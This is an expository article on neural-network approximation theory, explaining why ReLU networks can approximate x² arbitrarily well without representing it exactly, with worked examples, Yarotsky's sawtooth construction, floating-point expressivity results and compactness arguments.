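# Exact representation and approximation in neural networks: why a function outside a class can still be approximated arbitrarily well

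## Networks, classes of functions and the distance between functions

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. It takes one or more numbers as input, passes them through layers of simple units called neurons, and returns one or more numbers as output. Training changes the adjustable numbers until the outputs suit some purpose. Even before training, we can ask which functions a network could compute exactly and which it could approximate as closely as we like.

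The squaring function x² is the standard example of a function that some networks can approximate arbitrarily well but cannot represent exactly. Many networks use neurons that apply the "rectified linear unit", ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The graph of a ReLU network with one input consists of finitely many straight pieces. A parabola has no straight piece, so a ReLU network can only approximate x², as Huybrechs (2025) points out in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*. Huybrechs also constructs a ReLU network with 112 billion parameters (all but 15.4 million of them zero) that sorts 16,384 numbers with no error, but neither that network nor a larger one could square every number between 0 and 1 exactly. For any positive tolerance, however, some ReLU network stays within that tolerance of x² everywhere on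 that interval.

There is no contradiction here, but seeing why takes some vocabulary.

### A small network, worked by hand

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds another number (the bias), and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to the result. Put r neurons side by side, let them all read the same input x, and add up their outputs with further weights. The result is a network with one hidden layer, a hidden layer being any layer between input and output:

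h(x) = c₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + c₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + … + cᵣσ(wᵣx + bᵣ) + d

With several inputs, each wⱼ becomes a list of weights, one per input. A deeper network passes the outputs of each hidden layer to the next as inputs and takes the weighted sum only at the end. Width is the number of neurons in a layer. Depth is the number of hidden layers, as in Petersen and Zech's textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2025). Some other works, including *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), add one for the output step, so the definition of depth can differ between two theorems being compared.

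Jiao and colleagues give a convenient example with three ReLU neurons:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

Here is what each neuron contributes at a few inputs.

| x | 2·ReLU(x) | −4·ReLU(x − ½) | 2·ReLU(x − 1) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ¼ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ¾ | 1½ | −1 | 0 | ½ |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −6 | 2 | 0 |

The graph is a tent. It is zero up to x = 0, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = ½, falls in a straight line to zero at x = 1, and stays at zero after that. Each neuron produces one bend, at the point where its input changes sign. The slope goes from 0 to 2, then to −2, then back to 0.

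### Weights, functions and classes

The example contains three things that are easy to confuse: the weights, the function they produce, and the set of all functions that other weights would produce.

The weights are ten numbers: three w's, three b's, three c's and d. The function is the tent g. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks of fixed size*, use "network" only for the weights and call the function the network's "realization", whereas Petersen and Zech use "network" for the function. Whichever word is used, the distinction matters because many settings of the weights give the same function. Reordering the neurons leaves the function unchanged, as does doubling a ReLU neuron's w and b while halving its c, since ReLU(2t) = 2·ReLU(t).

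Even the number of neurons can differ. Petersen and Zech build the same tent from two neurons, as ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2). This agrees with g on the interval from 0 to 1, but at x = 2 it gives 4 − 6 = −2, where g gives 0. Whether two networks compute the same function therefore depends on the domain, the set of inputs being considered.

A network's architecture consists of the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer and the activation function, but not the weights. Engineers usually fix the architecture first, and training then adjusts only the weights. A hypothesis class is the set of functions that the networks under discussion can compute, so it depends on whether those networks all share one architecture or may have any width. Hutter, in the tutorial *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, writes Mᵣ(σ) for the set of functions that networks with one hidden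 layer of r neurons and activation function σ can compute, and M(σ) for the union of these sets over all r.

The sum of two functions in a fixed-width class can fall outside that class but still belong to the union. For example, g(x) + g(x − 2) has two tents and six bends. Each ReLU neuron supplies at most one bend, so no three-neuron network can compute this sum on the whole line, although three neurons are enough for each tent separately. A six-neuron network can compute the sum, so it belongs to the union. Every network in the union is finite, but there is no upper limit on the choice of width.

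Famous theorems sometimes mention only briefly that the class of functions is a union over all widths. For example, *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) states that a single hidden layer can achieve any desired accuracy, "provided sufficiently many hidden units are available". Without that condition, the statement would be false for the networks people ordinarily use.

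### How far apart two functions are

We measure how close two functions are by their uniform distance, which is the largest gap between them anywhere on the domain. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the line x can be represented by a ReLU network with one neuron, since ReLU(x) = x there. The gap between this line and x² is x − x², which is largest at x = ½, where it equals ¼, so the uniform distance between the two functions is ¼.

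The mean distance averages the gap instead. In its general form, the L^p distance, one raises the gap to a power p ≥ 1, integrates over the domain and takes the p-th root:

‖f − h‖ₚ = ( ∫ |f(x) − h(x)|^p dx )^(1/p)

The distance between x and x² on the same interval is ½ − ⅓ = 1/6 for p = 1 and about 0.18 for p = 2.

The two kinds of distance roughly agree in this example, but they can differ greatly. Compressing the tent horizontally by a factor of 100 gives g(100x), which is again a three-neuron ReLU network, with larger weights. Its graph has a spike of height 1 between 0 and 0.01. Its mean distance (p = 1) from the zero function is the area of the spike, 0.005, while its uniform distance from zero is 1, however thin the spike becomes. The spike is negligible if only the typical input matters, but not if a guarantee is needed at every input. On an interval of length 1, the average gap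 can never exceed the largest gap, so uniform closeness guarantees mean closeness, but mean closeness does not guarantee uniform closeness.

The uniform distance also needs a suitable domain. In ordinary space, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, meaning that it contains its boundary and does not extend to infinity. The interval [0, 1], with both endpoints, is compact, and so is a solid cube with its faces. The whole line is not compact, and ReLU networks cannot approximate x² uniformly on it. Far enough out in either direction, a ReLU network with one input is a straight line, and x² outgrows every straight line, so the uniform distance is infinite for every network. The distance can also be infinite when an endpoint is missing. On the interval from 0 to 1 without the point 0, the function 1/x is continuous but unbounded, while every ReLU network is bounded. Petersen and Zech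 therefore define universal approximation only on compact sets, and their definition lets the choice of network depend on both the compact set and the tolerance.

### The square root of 2 as a model

A number can also lie outside a class and still be approximated arbitrarily well by members of that class. For example, √2 is irrational, meaning that it does not equal any fraction of whole numbers. But the fractions 1.4, 1.41 and 1.414 (14/10, 141/100 and 1414/1000) differ from √2 by less than 0.02, 0.005 and 0.0003, respectively. If the sequence continues with more digits of √2, then for any positive tolerance, all terms from some point on are within that tolerance of √2. This makes √2 the limit of a sequence of rational numbers.

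Four more terms follow from this, and they work for functions just as they do for numbers once a distance is in place.

The closure of a set is the set together with every limit of a sequence of its members. The closure of the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is the interval [0, 1]. It includes 1, for example, because the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on approaches 1. For networks, Hutter describes the closure of M(σ) as the set of functions that a sufficiently wide network can approximate arbitrarily well.

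A set is closed if it equals its closure, which means that no sequence in the set has a limit outside it. The whole numbers are closed, and so are the straight-line functions on [0, 1], since a limit of straight lines is a straight line. A function outside a closed class is a positive distance from it. For example, the distance from x² to the straight lines is 1/8, and the line x − 1/8 attains it.

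A set is dense in a larger space if its closure is the whole space. The rational numbers are dense in the real numbers. Weierstrass proved that the polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on a closed interval, in the uniform distance.

Polynomials and ReLU networks differ in which functions they can represent exactly. The function |x| has a corner at 0, so no polynomial equals it on [−1, 1], though polynomials can approximate it to any accuracy. Two ReLU neurons compute it exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The function x² is itself a polynomial, but ReLU networks can only approximate it. Whether a function lies outside a class depends on both the function and the class, so being outside one does not mean that the function is complicated.

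The closure also depends on the distance. As a ramp from 0 to 1 gets steeper, it approaches a sudden jump in the mean distance but not in the uniform distance. Petersen and colleagues found that the class of functions computed by ReLU networks of one fixed architecture with a single hidden layer is closed in the uniform distance but not in the mean distance.

In the model, getting ever closer to √2 takes ever larger denominators. No fraction with a denominator up to 100 is closer to √2 than 0.00007. Getting ever closer to x² on [0, 1] likewise takes ever larger networks. With three ReLU neurons in one hidden layer, a network's graph has at most three bends and therefore at most four straight pieces, so one piece covers an interval of length at least ¼. On an interval of length ℓ, every straight line differs from x² somewhere by at least ℓ²/8. Whatever the values of its ten weights, the network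 therefore differs from x² somewhere by at least 1/128.

### There is one network, or there is one for each tolerance

With a class of networks, a target function f and a domain in hand, the two notions read as follows.

Exact representation: there is a network h in the class such that h(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain.

A class of networks approximates a function f to any accuracy in the uniform distance if, for every tolerance ε > 0, the class contains a network h such that |h(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the domain.

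Exact representation and approximation differ only in the order of "there is a network" and "for every tolerance". Two values are equal exactly when their difference is within every positive tolerance, so h(x) = f(x) means the same as "|h(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every ε > 0". Exact representation therefore means that there is a network h such that, for every ε > 0, |h(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x. Approximation means that, for every ε > 0, there is a network h such that |h(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x, so the network can change with ε. Similarly, for every number there is a larger one, but there is no number larger than all the others.

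If the tolerance is chosen first, the network can depend on it. For x² on [0, 1], Jiao and colleagues give a family of ReLU networks at most five neurons wide in which the network with J hidden layers has a largest error of 1/4^(J+1). This error is never zero, so no single network in the family meets every tolerance, but a deep enough one meets any given tolerance. Within this family, a tolerance of 0.1 needs one hidden layer, 0.01 needs three, 0.001 needs four, and a millionth needs nine. The network with nine hidden layers still has a largest error of almost a millionth, so a tolerance of a ten-millionth needs a deeper network.

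A class that represents f exactly also approximates it, because the network that equals f has zero error. The converse fails exactly when f lies in the closure of the class but not in the class itself. For example, fractions can get arbitrarily close to √2 without equalling it, and ReLU networks can do the same with x² on [0, 1].

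## Exact representation: which functions a network class contains

To show that a class contains a function, it is enough to find one network in the class that computes it exactly. Showing that a class does not contain a function is harder, because it means ruling out infinitely many networks of every width and depth. The standard method is to find a property that every network in the class has and show that the function lacks it.

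Such properties exist because networks consist of only a few operations. Suppose the inputs have some property, and both taking weighted sums with a bias and applying the activation function preserve it. Then every neuron in the first hidden layer has the property, hence every neuron in the second, and so on up to the output. This argument does not depend on the number of neurons or layers, so it holds for networks of any size.

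### ReLU networks compute the piecewise-linear functions and no others

For ReLU networks, the property is being continuous and piecewise linear (CPWL). A continuous function is CPWL if its domain splits into finitely many flat-sided regions (intervals on a line, polygons in a plane, some of them unbounded) and the function is affine on each region. Affine means that the function is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input.

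Each input is affine on the whole domain, so it is CPWL with a single piece. If u and v are CPWL functions, their pieces overlap in finitely many regions. Both functions are affine on each region, and so is any weighted sum of them. The weighted sum is therefore CPWL.

If u changes sign within a piece, it does so along a straight cut. ReLU(u) equals u on the positive side of the cut and 0 on the other, and the two match along the cut. ReLU(u) is therefore CPWL, with at most twice as many pieces as u. Applying this argument to each layer in turn shows that every ReLU network is CPWL, which *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements* (2018) states as a lemma for any number of inputs and outputs.

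The function x² fails this test on every interval because no part of a parabola is straight. So does sin x, whose second derivative is zero only at isolated points. Safran (2026) writes in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* that studies of the limits of exact computation usually target CPWL functions because ReLU networks cannot represent quadratics exactly.

The definition also requires the number of pieces to be finite. A zigzag with one tooth between each whole number and the next consists of straight pieces, but it has infinitely many of them, so no ReLU network can compute it on the whole line. A ReLU network can compute it on any bounded interval, because it has finitely many pieces there.

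That last claim relies on the converse, which Arora, Basu and colleagues proved in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016): for every CPWL function there is a ReLU network that computes it. With one input, the graph itself gives the network. If the graph bends at b₁ < b₂ < … and its successive slopes are s₀, s₁, s₂, …, then

f(x) = f(b₁) − s₀·ReLU(b₁ − x) + s₁·ReLU(x − b₁) + (s₂ − s₁)·ReLU(x − b₂) + …

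The first two neurons produce the pieces on either side of the first bend, and each later neuron changes the slope at one more bend. One hidden layer of at most p neurons is therefore enough for a function with p pieces. A single hidden layer must have at least p − 1 neurons, one for each bend, though deeper networks can compute some functions with far fewer. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has one bend, at 0, and slopes −1 and 1.

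Several inputs take more work, because the pieces can meet in complicated ways. Arora and colleagues start from a theorem that Wang and Sun published in 2005: every CPWL function of n inputs is a sum, with plus and minus signs, of functions that are each the maximum of at most n + 1 affine functions. A network can compute the maximum of two numbers as

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

and it already has a way to compute absolute values. It finds the maximum of a longer list as a knockout tournament would, by comparing pairs, then the winners, and so on. Adding up the results gives the CPWL function. The number of rounds grows with n, but Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need*, proved that two hidden layers are always enough.

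For ReLU networks of unlimited size, then, asking whether some network computes f is the same as asking whether f is CPWL.

### A different activation gives a different class

Another common activation function is tanh(t) = (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/(eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ), an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. It is analytic, which means that near each point it equals its Taylor series. Sums and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so every tanh network is analytic, whatever its size. An analytic function has a derivative at every point, but |x| has none at 0, so no tanh network computes |x| exactly on an interval around 0, although two ReLU neurons do.

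Here the inherited property, analyticity, is necessary but not sufficient. The function x is analytic, yet no tanh network with a hidden layer equals x on any interval. Two analytic functions on the line that agree on an interval, however short, agree everywhere, so a tanh network that equalled x between 0 and 1 would equal x on the whole line. This is impossible because each tanh neuron stays between −1 and 1, so the network's output is bounded, while x is not. The same argument excludes x².

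The ReLU class and the tanh class share only the constant functions, even on a single short interval. A function in both classes is CPWL and analytic, so it is affine, and an affine tanh network is constant. Yet each class can approximate every member of the other as closely as we like on a closed interval. Exact membership therefore depends much more on the choice of activation than approximation does.

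A network can represent x² exactly if each neuron squares the output of ReLU. Two neurons are enough, since x² = ReLU(x)² + ReLU(−x)². *Exact Representation of Piecewise Polynomial Finite Element Functions by Two-Hidden-Layer Multilayer Perceptrons* (Hu, Jin and Xu, 2026) extends this result to functions that equal a polynomial of degree at most k on each piece of a bounded region cut into triangles (or intervals, tetrahedra and so on). Engineers use such functions to solve differential equations numerically. Two hidden layers represent all of them exactly, for any k and any number of inputs.

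The first hidden layer uses the activation σ(t) = 1 + t for t > 0 and σ(t) = 0 otherwise, which is ReLU plus a jump. Two neurons can recover each part separately, since 2σ(t) − σ(2t) equals 1 and σ(2t) − σ(t) equals t for t > 0, and both equal 0 otherwise. The jump lets the network confine a polynomial to a single triangle. The second hidden layer applies ReLU and raises the result to the power k, which supplies the polynomials. In the plane with k = 2, the basic construction sets the function to zero on the edges of the triangles and needs at most six second-layer neurons per triangle, which is the number of coefficients in a quadratic in two variables. Hu and colleagues compute all the weights directly from the triangles and the polynomials, without training.

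With k = 2, this class contains |x| and x² on an interval around 0. It does not contain x³, because all its members are piecewise polynomials of degree at most 2. The class does not contain sin x for any k, because sin x does not equal a polynomial on any interval.

### Fitting finitely many points

So far the domain has been an interval or larger. On a finite set of inputs, the inherited-property test rules out almost nothing, because a finite set of points contains no curves or corners. An exact fit is impossible only if the data set lists the same input twice with different outputs.

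Take four points on the parabola: (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). Joined by straight lines, they give slopes of 1, 3 and 5. Start with a neuron of slope 1 at the first input, and at each of the next two inputs add a neuron that increases the slope by 2:

h(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

| x | ReLU(x) | 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 2·ReLU(x − 2) | h(x) | x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
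| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1½ | 1½ | 1 | 0 | 2½ | 2¼ |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 16 | 44 | 100 |

The network equals x² at all four data points, but not at 1½ or 10. The recipe works for any n points with distinct inputs and takes n − 1 neurons, plus a constant if the first output is not zero. With several inputs, the recipe uses the weighted sum w·x in place of x, with weights w chosen so that w·x is different for every data point. Such weights always exist, because each pair of points rules out only the w perpendicular to the line through them. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) note in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* that earlier work had fitted n arbitrary input-output pairs using shallow networks with a number of parameters proportional to n, and using deep networks with fewer.

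An exact fit to the data does not determine a network's values between the data points. Let z(x) be the distance from x to the nearest of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. It is CPWL with eight pieces, so eight ReLU neurons can compute it, and it is zero only at the four data points. The network h(x) + 1000·z(x) therefore also fits the data exactly, but it differs from h at every other input. At 1½, for example, it gives 502½. Neither network represents the function the data came from.

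### Exact circuits

A digital computer can store only finitely many numbers, so any function between such numbers amounts to a finite, though very large, data set. In *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) consider numbers with a sign, q + 1 binary digits before the point and q after it. For q = 3, these are the 255 multiples of ⅛ from −15⅞ to 15⅞. They prove that any function that takes d such numbers and returns one can be computed exactly by a ReLU network.

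The proof builds a lookup table. For each possible input, it constructs a spike, a function that equals 1 at that input and 0 at all others. The network multiplies each spike by the desired output at that input and adds up the results. These desired outputs are the network's final weights, and only they depend on the function being represented. With q = 3, the network needs 255 spikes for one input variable, 65,025 for two, and more than 10²⁴ for ten. Kratsios and colleagues call the worst-case number of parameters "wildly infeasible".

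Their main theorem avoids the table when a circuit for the function is available. A circuit is a network of simple operations, or gates, that feed into each other without loops, and the theorem replaces each gate with a small ReLU network. For bits a and b, for instance, these formulas are exact:

- NOT a = 1 − a
- a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- a OR b = a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1)

If a and b are both 0.8, the formula for AND gives 0.6, which is not a truth value, but the gates in a Boolean circuit only receive 0 or 1. The ReLU network has about the same shape as the circuit, and its size grows with the number of gates.

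Restricting inputs to a grid can change which functions a network class contains. No ReLU network multiplies two real inputs exactly, since setting both inputs to x would give x², which no ReLU network computes exactly on an interval. On the grid, Kratsios and colleagues multiply exactly with a ReLU network whose depth and width are of order q², using the computer's convention that results too large to store wrap around, as on an odometer. Given the same input twice, this network also computes its square exactly under that convention.

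They conclude that "no reasoning task lies beyond the reach of neural networks". This is true in the sense that for every function between finite sets, there exists a network that represents it exactly, so the conclusion does not distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Easy and hard tasks differ in the size of the network they need. A function that a small circuit can compute has a small network, whereas the general bound for a yes-or-no function of B bits is of order 2ᴮ parameters.

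### Networks that round

When all output values come from a finite set, exact representation and approximation to any accuracy are the same. Different values in the set are at least some fixed gap apart, so a network that is closer than that gap to a target with values in the same set, on every input, equals the target. Every class of such functions is therefore closed.

In finite arithmetic, networks can represent a target exactly or approximate it arbitrarily well only if the target's values are numbers the computer can store. Suppose that a computer stores only the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The square of 0.5 is 0.25, which is not among them, so every network has an error of at least 0.05 at that input. Some network may equal the rounded square at all eleven inputs, but no sequence of networks converges to x² itself. Over the real numbers, x² is a limit of ReLU networks, although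 no ReLU network equals it.

Park and colleagues account for rounding in their definition of universal approximation. They allow the network's error at x to exceed the distance from f(x) to the nearest representable number by at most ε. Changing the weights or enlarging the network cannot reduce that distance.

There is a further complication. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent, and they round after every addition and multiplication. A formula that is exact over the real numbers can then fail. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, give the example of a small ReLU network for the smaller of two numbers:

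½·(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x))

If x = 1 and y is so small that 1 + y and 1 − y both round to 1, the network returns 0 instead of y.

Despite such failures, they prove that for any function f of any number of variables, there is a floating-point network that equals the rounded version of f whenever the inputs are floating-point numbers between −1 and 1. The theorem holds for ReLU, tanh and most other common activations, and f need not be continuous. This is possible, again, because the network has to match only finitely many input–output pairs, though the proof also has to control rounding errors and overflow.

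The theorem even covers the identity activation σ(t) = t, although a network with this activation is always affine over the real numbers. Rounding removes this restriction. For example, with two significant decimal digits, adding 10 to 1.4 gives 11.4, which rounds to 11, and subtracting 10 leaves 1. Starting from 1.6 leaves 2. The computation (x + 10) − 10 therefore gives a step function instead of a straight line, with no activation function at all. Hwang and colleagues deduce that programs made only of floating-point additions and multiplications can reproduce any terminating floating-point program with finite inputs.

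Inherited properties still determine which functions a class contains in finite arithmetic, but the properties are different. If the first hidden layer gives the same values for two inputs whatever its weights, every network built on it gives the same output for both. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* to show that networks with certain activations, including the cosine, cannot represent every function if the inputs include sufficiently large numbers. A weight large enough for a cosine layer to distinguish 0 from the smallest positive floating-point number would cause overflow at the large inputs. With a smaller weight, the weighted sums for the two inputs can differ only if both are close to 0, where the cosine is so flat that both values round to 1. Over the real numbers, cosine networks can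 distinguish any two different inputs.

For ReLU, tanh, sine and many other activations, three hidden layers are enough to represent every function on a very wide range of floating-point inputs. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2025) proved an earlier version of this result, assuming that the computer adds numbers from left to right and computes activations with perfect rounding. The 2026 proof needs neither assumption. Removing the first matters because graphics processors add numbers in whatever order suits the hardware, and with rounding the order can change the sum.

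Similar results hold for fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced and require fewer computing resources. *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2024) shows that networks with common activation functions can represent every function from fixed-point numbers to fixed-point numbers, even if every weight is 1 or −1. The paper's model rounds only once per weighted sum and stores biases more precisely than weights.

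Rounding can also take functions out of a class. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, reads a sequence of inputs. If it computes with real numbers and has no information about positions, reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) show in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* that floating-point transformers can violate this symmetry, because their sums depend on the order of addition. On long sequences, these transformers also cannot represent some functions that have the symmetry, because repeated addition stalls. With two significant decimal digits, repeatedly adding 1 gives 98, 99, 100 and then 100 forever, since 101 rounds to 100.

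Network size still matters when arithmetic is finite. If each number can take F values, there are F^(F^d) functions from d inputs to one output. An architecture with P parameters has at most F^P settings, so it can represent all these functions only if P is at least F^d. A lookup table, which has F^d entries, is therefore close to the smallest architecture that can represent every function.

Particular functions can need much smaller networks. There are about a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, and a table of squares would need an entry for each. The networks of Jiao and colleagues, whose error falls by a factor of four with each hidden layer, come within 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) of x² with 11 hidden layers of at most five neurons, if their internal arithmetic is exact. In *On Minimum Depth and Width of Floating-Point Neural Networks*, Park, Park and Hwang study the smallest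 floating-point ReLU networks that can represent every floating-point function. Their lay summary reports that rounding can require larger or more complicated designs than the theory of exact arithmetic suggests.

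## Approximation to any accuracy: how a limit leaves the class

Over the real numbers, no ReLU network equals x² on [0, 1], but it is easy to write down a sequence of ReLU networks that converges to it. Mark N + 1 equally spaced points on the parabola, at x = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and join neighbouring points with straight lines. The first line has slope 1/N, and each later line is steeper than the one before by 2/N. One hidden layer of N neurons therefore computes the whole graph:

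f(x) = (1/N)·ReLU(x) + (2/N)·ReLU(x − 1/N) + … + (2/N)·ReLU(x − (N−1)/N)

Between neighbouring points a and b, the line exceeds x² by (x − a)(b − x). This product is zero at both ends and largest halfway, where each factor is 1/(2N). The largest error on every interval is therefore 1/(4N²), which is 0.0025 for N = 10 and 0.000025 for N = 100. Any N of at least 1/(2√ε) keeps the error within a tolerance ε.

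The lines all lie above the parabola, so lowering them all by 1/(8N²) halves the maximum error. No continuous function with N straight pieces has a smaller maximum error, because the argument that gave 1/128 for four pieces gives 1/(8N²) for N pieces. For example, an error of one millionth requires at least 354 pieces.

The minimum error is only slightly smaller under the mean distance. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same piece-by-piece argument to bound the mean distance with p = 2 for ½x². For x², the calculation gives a distance of at least about 0.075/N² from every function with N pieces.

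### Yarotsky's sawtooth construction

A deep network can produce many pieces from few neurons. In *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, Yarotsky (2016) starts from the three-neuron tent g and applies it twice. As x goes from 0 to ½, g(x) rises from 0 to 1, so g(g(x)) forms a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, g(x) falls back to 0, and g(g(x)) forms a second tent. Each further application of g doubles the number of teeth, so the function gₛ, which applies g s times, is a sawtooth with 2^(s−1) teeth of height 1. Yarotsky credits this sawtooth to Telgarsky and observes that such functions are exactly what is needed to refine an approximation to x².

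Start with the line f₀(x) = x, which equals x² at 0 and 1. To make it correct at ½ as well, we have to lower it there from ½ to ¼ without moving its ends. A tent of height ¼ does this:

f₁(x) = x − g(x)/4

The next points to correct are ¼ and ¾. There f₁ equals ⅛ and ⅝, while the squares are 1/16 and 9/16, so f₁ is too large by 1/16 at both. It is already correct at 0, ½ and 1. Two teeth of height 1/16 make the correction:

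f₂(x) = x − g(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16

| x | g(x) | g₂(x) | f₁(x) | f₂(x) | x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ⅛ | ¼ | ½ | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| ¼ | ½ | 1 | ⅛ | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| ⅜ | ¾ | ½ | 3/16 | 5/32 | 9/64 |
| ½ | 1 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| ¾ | ½ | 1 | ⅝ | 9/16 | 9/16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pattern continues because a line across an interval of length h exceeds x² at the midpoint by h²/4, wherever the interval is. All the teeth therefore need the same height, and a single sawtooth corrects every interval at once. (For x³ the gaps would vary from interval to interval, and a sawtooth with equal teeth would not fit.) After m steps,

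fₘ(x) = x − g(x)/4 − g₂(x)/4² − … − gₘ(x)/4ᵐ

This function joins 2ᵐ + 1 equally spaced points of the parabola, so its largest error is 1/(4·(2ᵐ)²) = 2^(−2m−2), which is 1/16 for m = 1 and 1/64 for m = 2. The table shows the 1/64 error at ⅛ and ⅜.

Petersen and Zech fit the construction into m hidden layers of three neurons each. In every layer, two neurons compute the next sawtooth from the previous one, and the third carries the running total. The total is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The table below compares the number of neurons in the two constructions.

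| Largest error allowed | One hidden layer, joining points | Composed tents |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 16 | 12 (4 layers) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 500 | 27 (9 layers) |
| 10⁻¹² | 500,000 | 57 (19 layers) |

Huybrechs reaches the same functions by folding the interval, which makes it easy to see what is still missing at each stage. Fold [0, 1] at ½, so that x and 1 − x land on the same point y between 0 and ½. Then

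x² = y² + 2·ReLU(x − ½)

holds exactly. At x = ¾, for instance, y = ¼ and the right-hand side is 1/16 + ½ = 9/16. The second term is a ReLU neuron, so only y² remains to compute, and y lies in an interval half as long. Folding again at ¼ leaves the square of a number between 0 and ¼. After m folds, a ReLU network has computed x² exactly except for the square of one number between 0 and 2⁻ᵐ. Replacing that square with zero gives an error of at most 4⁻ᵐ, and replacing it with a straight line gives fₘ. More folds make the missing square smaller, but after any finite number of folds there is still a square to compute.

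### Every network has finitely many pieces, but the limit has none

The function fₘ has 2ᵐ straight pieces, each covering an interval of length 2⁻ᵐ. As m grows, fₘ approaches x², which has no straight pieces.

*Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) bounds the number of pieces for any ReLU network with one input. Adding two functions with k and l pieces gives at most k + l pieces, and applying ReLU at most doubles the number. A layer of n neurons therefore multiplies the bound by 2n, so a network with m such layers has at most (2n)ᵐ pieces. This bound is finite for every network, but it is loose. The 27-neuron network in the table has 512 pieces, while its bound is 6⁹, about ten million.

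It also explains why the network with one hidden layer has to be so wide. Reaching an error of ε requires at least 1/√(8ε) pieces, so with a fixed number H of hidden layers, the width must grow at least in proportion to ε^(−1/(2H)). Yarotsky proved a bound with the same exponent for every function that has a continuous second derivative and is not a straight line.

The limit keeps some properties of the functions fₘ. Each fₘ is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, and so is x². Similarly, if every function in a uniformly convergent sequence has at most 100 pieces, so does the limit. But if each function is only required to have finitely many pieces, the limit may not have finitely many, because the number of pieces can grow without bound along the sequence.

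### No fixed activation gives every continuous function

None of the functions missing from the ReLU class is piecewise linear. Changing the activation function can't make the class complete. For any one continuous activation, there are continuous functions on [0, 1] that no network computes, whatever its width and depth.

The proof of this uses distance. Counting is not enough, because a single real weight has as many possible values as there are continuous functions on [0, 1]. Each continuous function on [0, 1] is a point in a space, with the uniform distance between points. The ball of radius r around a function f consists of the continuous functions that stay within r of f everywhere.

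**Bounded weights give a compact set of functions.** If a fixed architecture has P weights and biases, each between −C and C, the possible settings form a box in P dimensions. This box is closed and bounded, and therefore compact, which means that every infinite sequence of points in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the box. To find one, we cut the box in half and keep a half that contains infinitely many terms of the sequence, as at least one must. We then cut that half in the same way and continue, rotating through the P directions. Choosing a later term from each successive half gives a subsequence that converges to a single point.

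Small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the function. For example, if the weight and bias of a ReLU neuron each change by at most δ, its output changes by at most 2δ at every input between 0 and 1. A similar guarantee holds for the whole network if the activation is continuous and the weights are bounded. So if the weights converge, the functions converge uniformly.

For any sequence of functions computed by these networks, we can choose a setting of the weights in the box for each function. Some subsequence of these settings converges to a setting in the box, and the corresponding functions converge to the function given by the limiting weights, which therefore belongs to the set. The set of functions is thus compact, meaning that every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. Petersen and colleagues state this result for every architecture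 and every continuous activation, in both the uniform and the mean distance. A compact set is also closed, so it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its functions.

**A compact set of functions contains no ball.** Suppose one contained every function within r of some function f. Take a tent of height r over the interval from ½ to 1, another over ¼ to ½, another over ⅛ to ¼, and so on, and add each tent separately to f. The resulting functions all lie in the ball, but any two of them differ by r at the peak of a tent, so no subsequence converges. This contradicts compactness.

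The argument depends on the space of functions having infinitely many dimensions. In three-dimensional space, a ball of radius r can contain only finitely many points that are at least r apart, and a ball that includes its surface is compact. A set has "empty interior" if it contains no ball. Here, that means every function in the set has continuous functions arbitrarily close to it that are outside the set.

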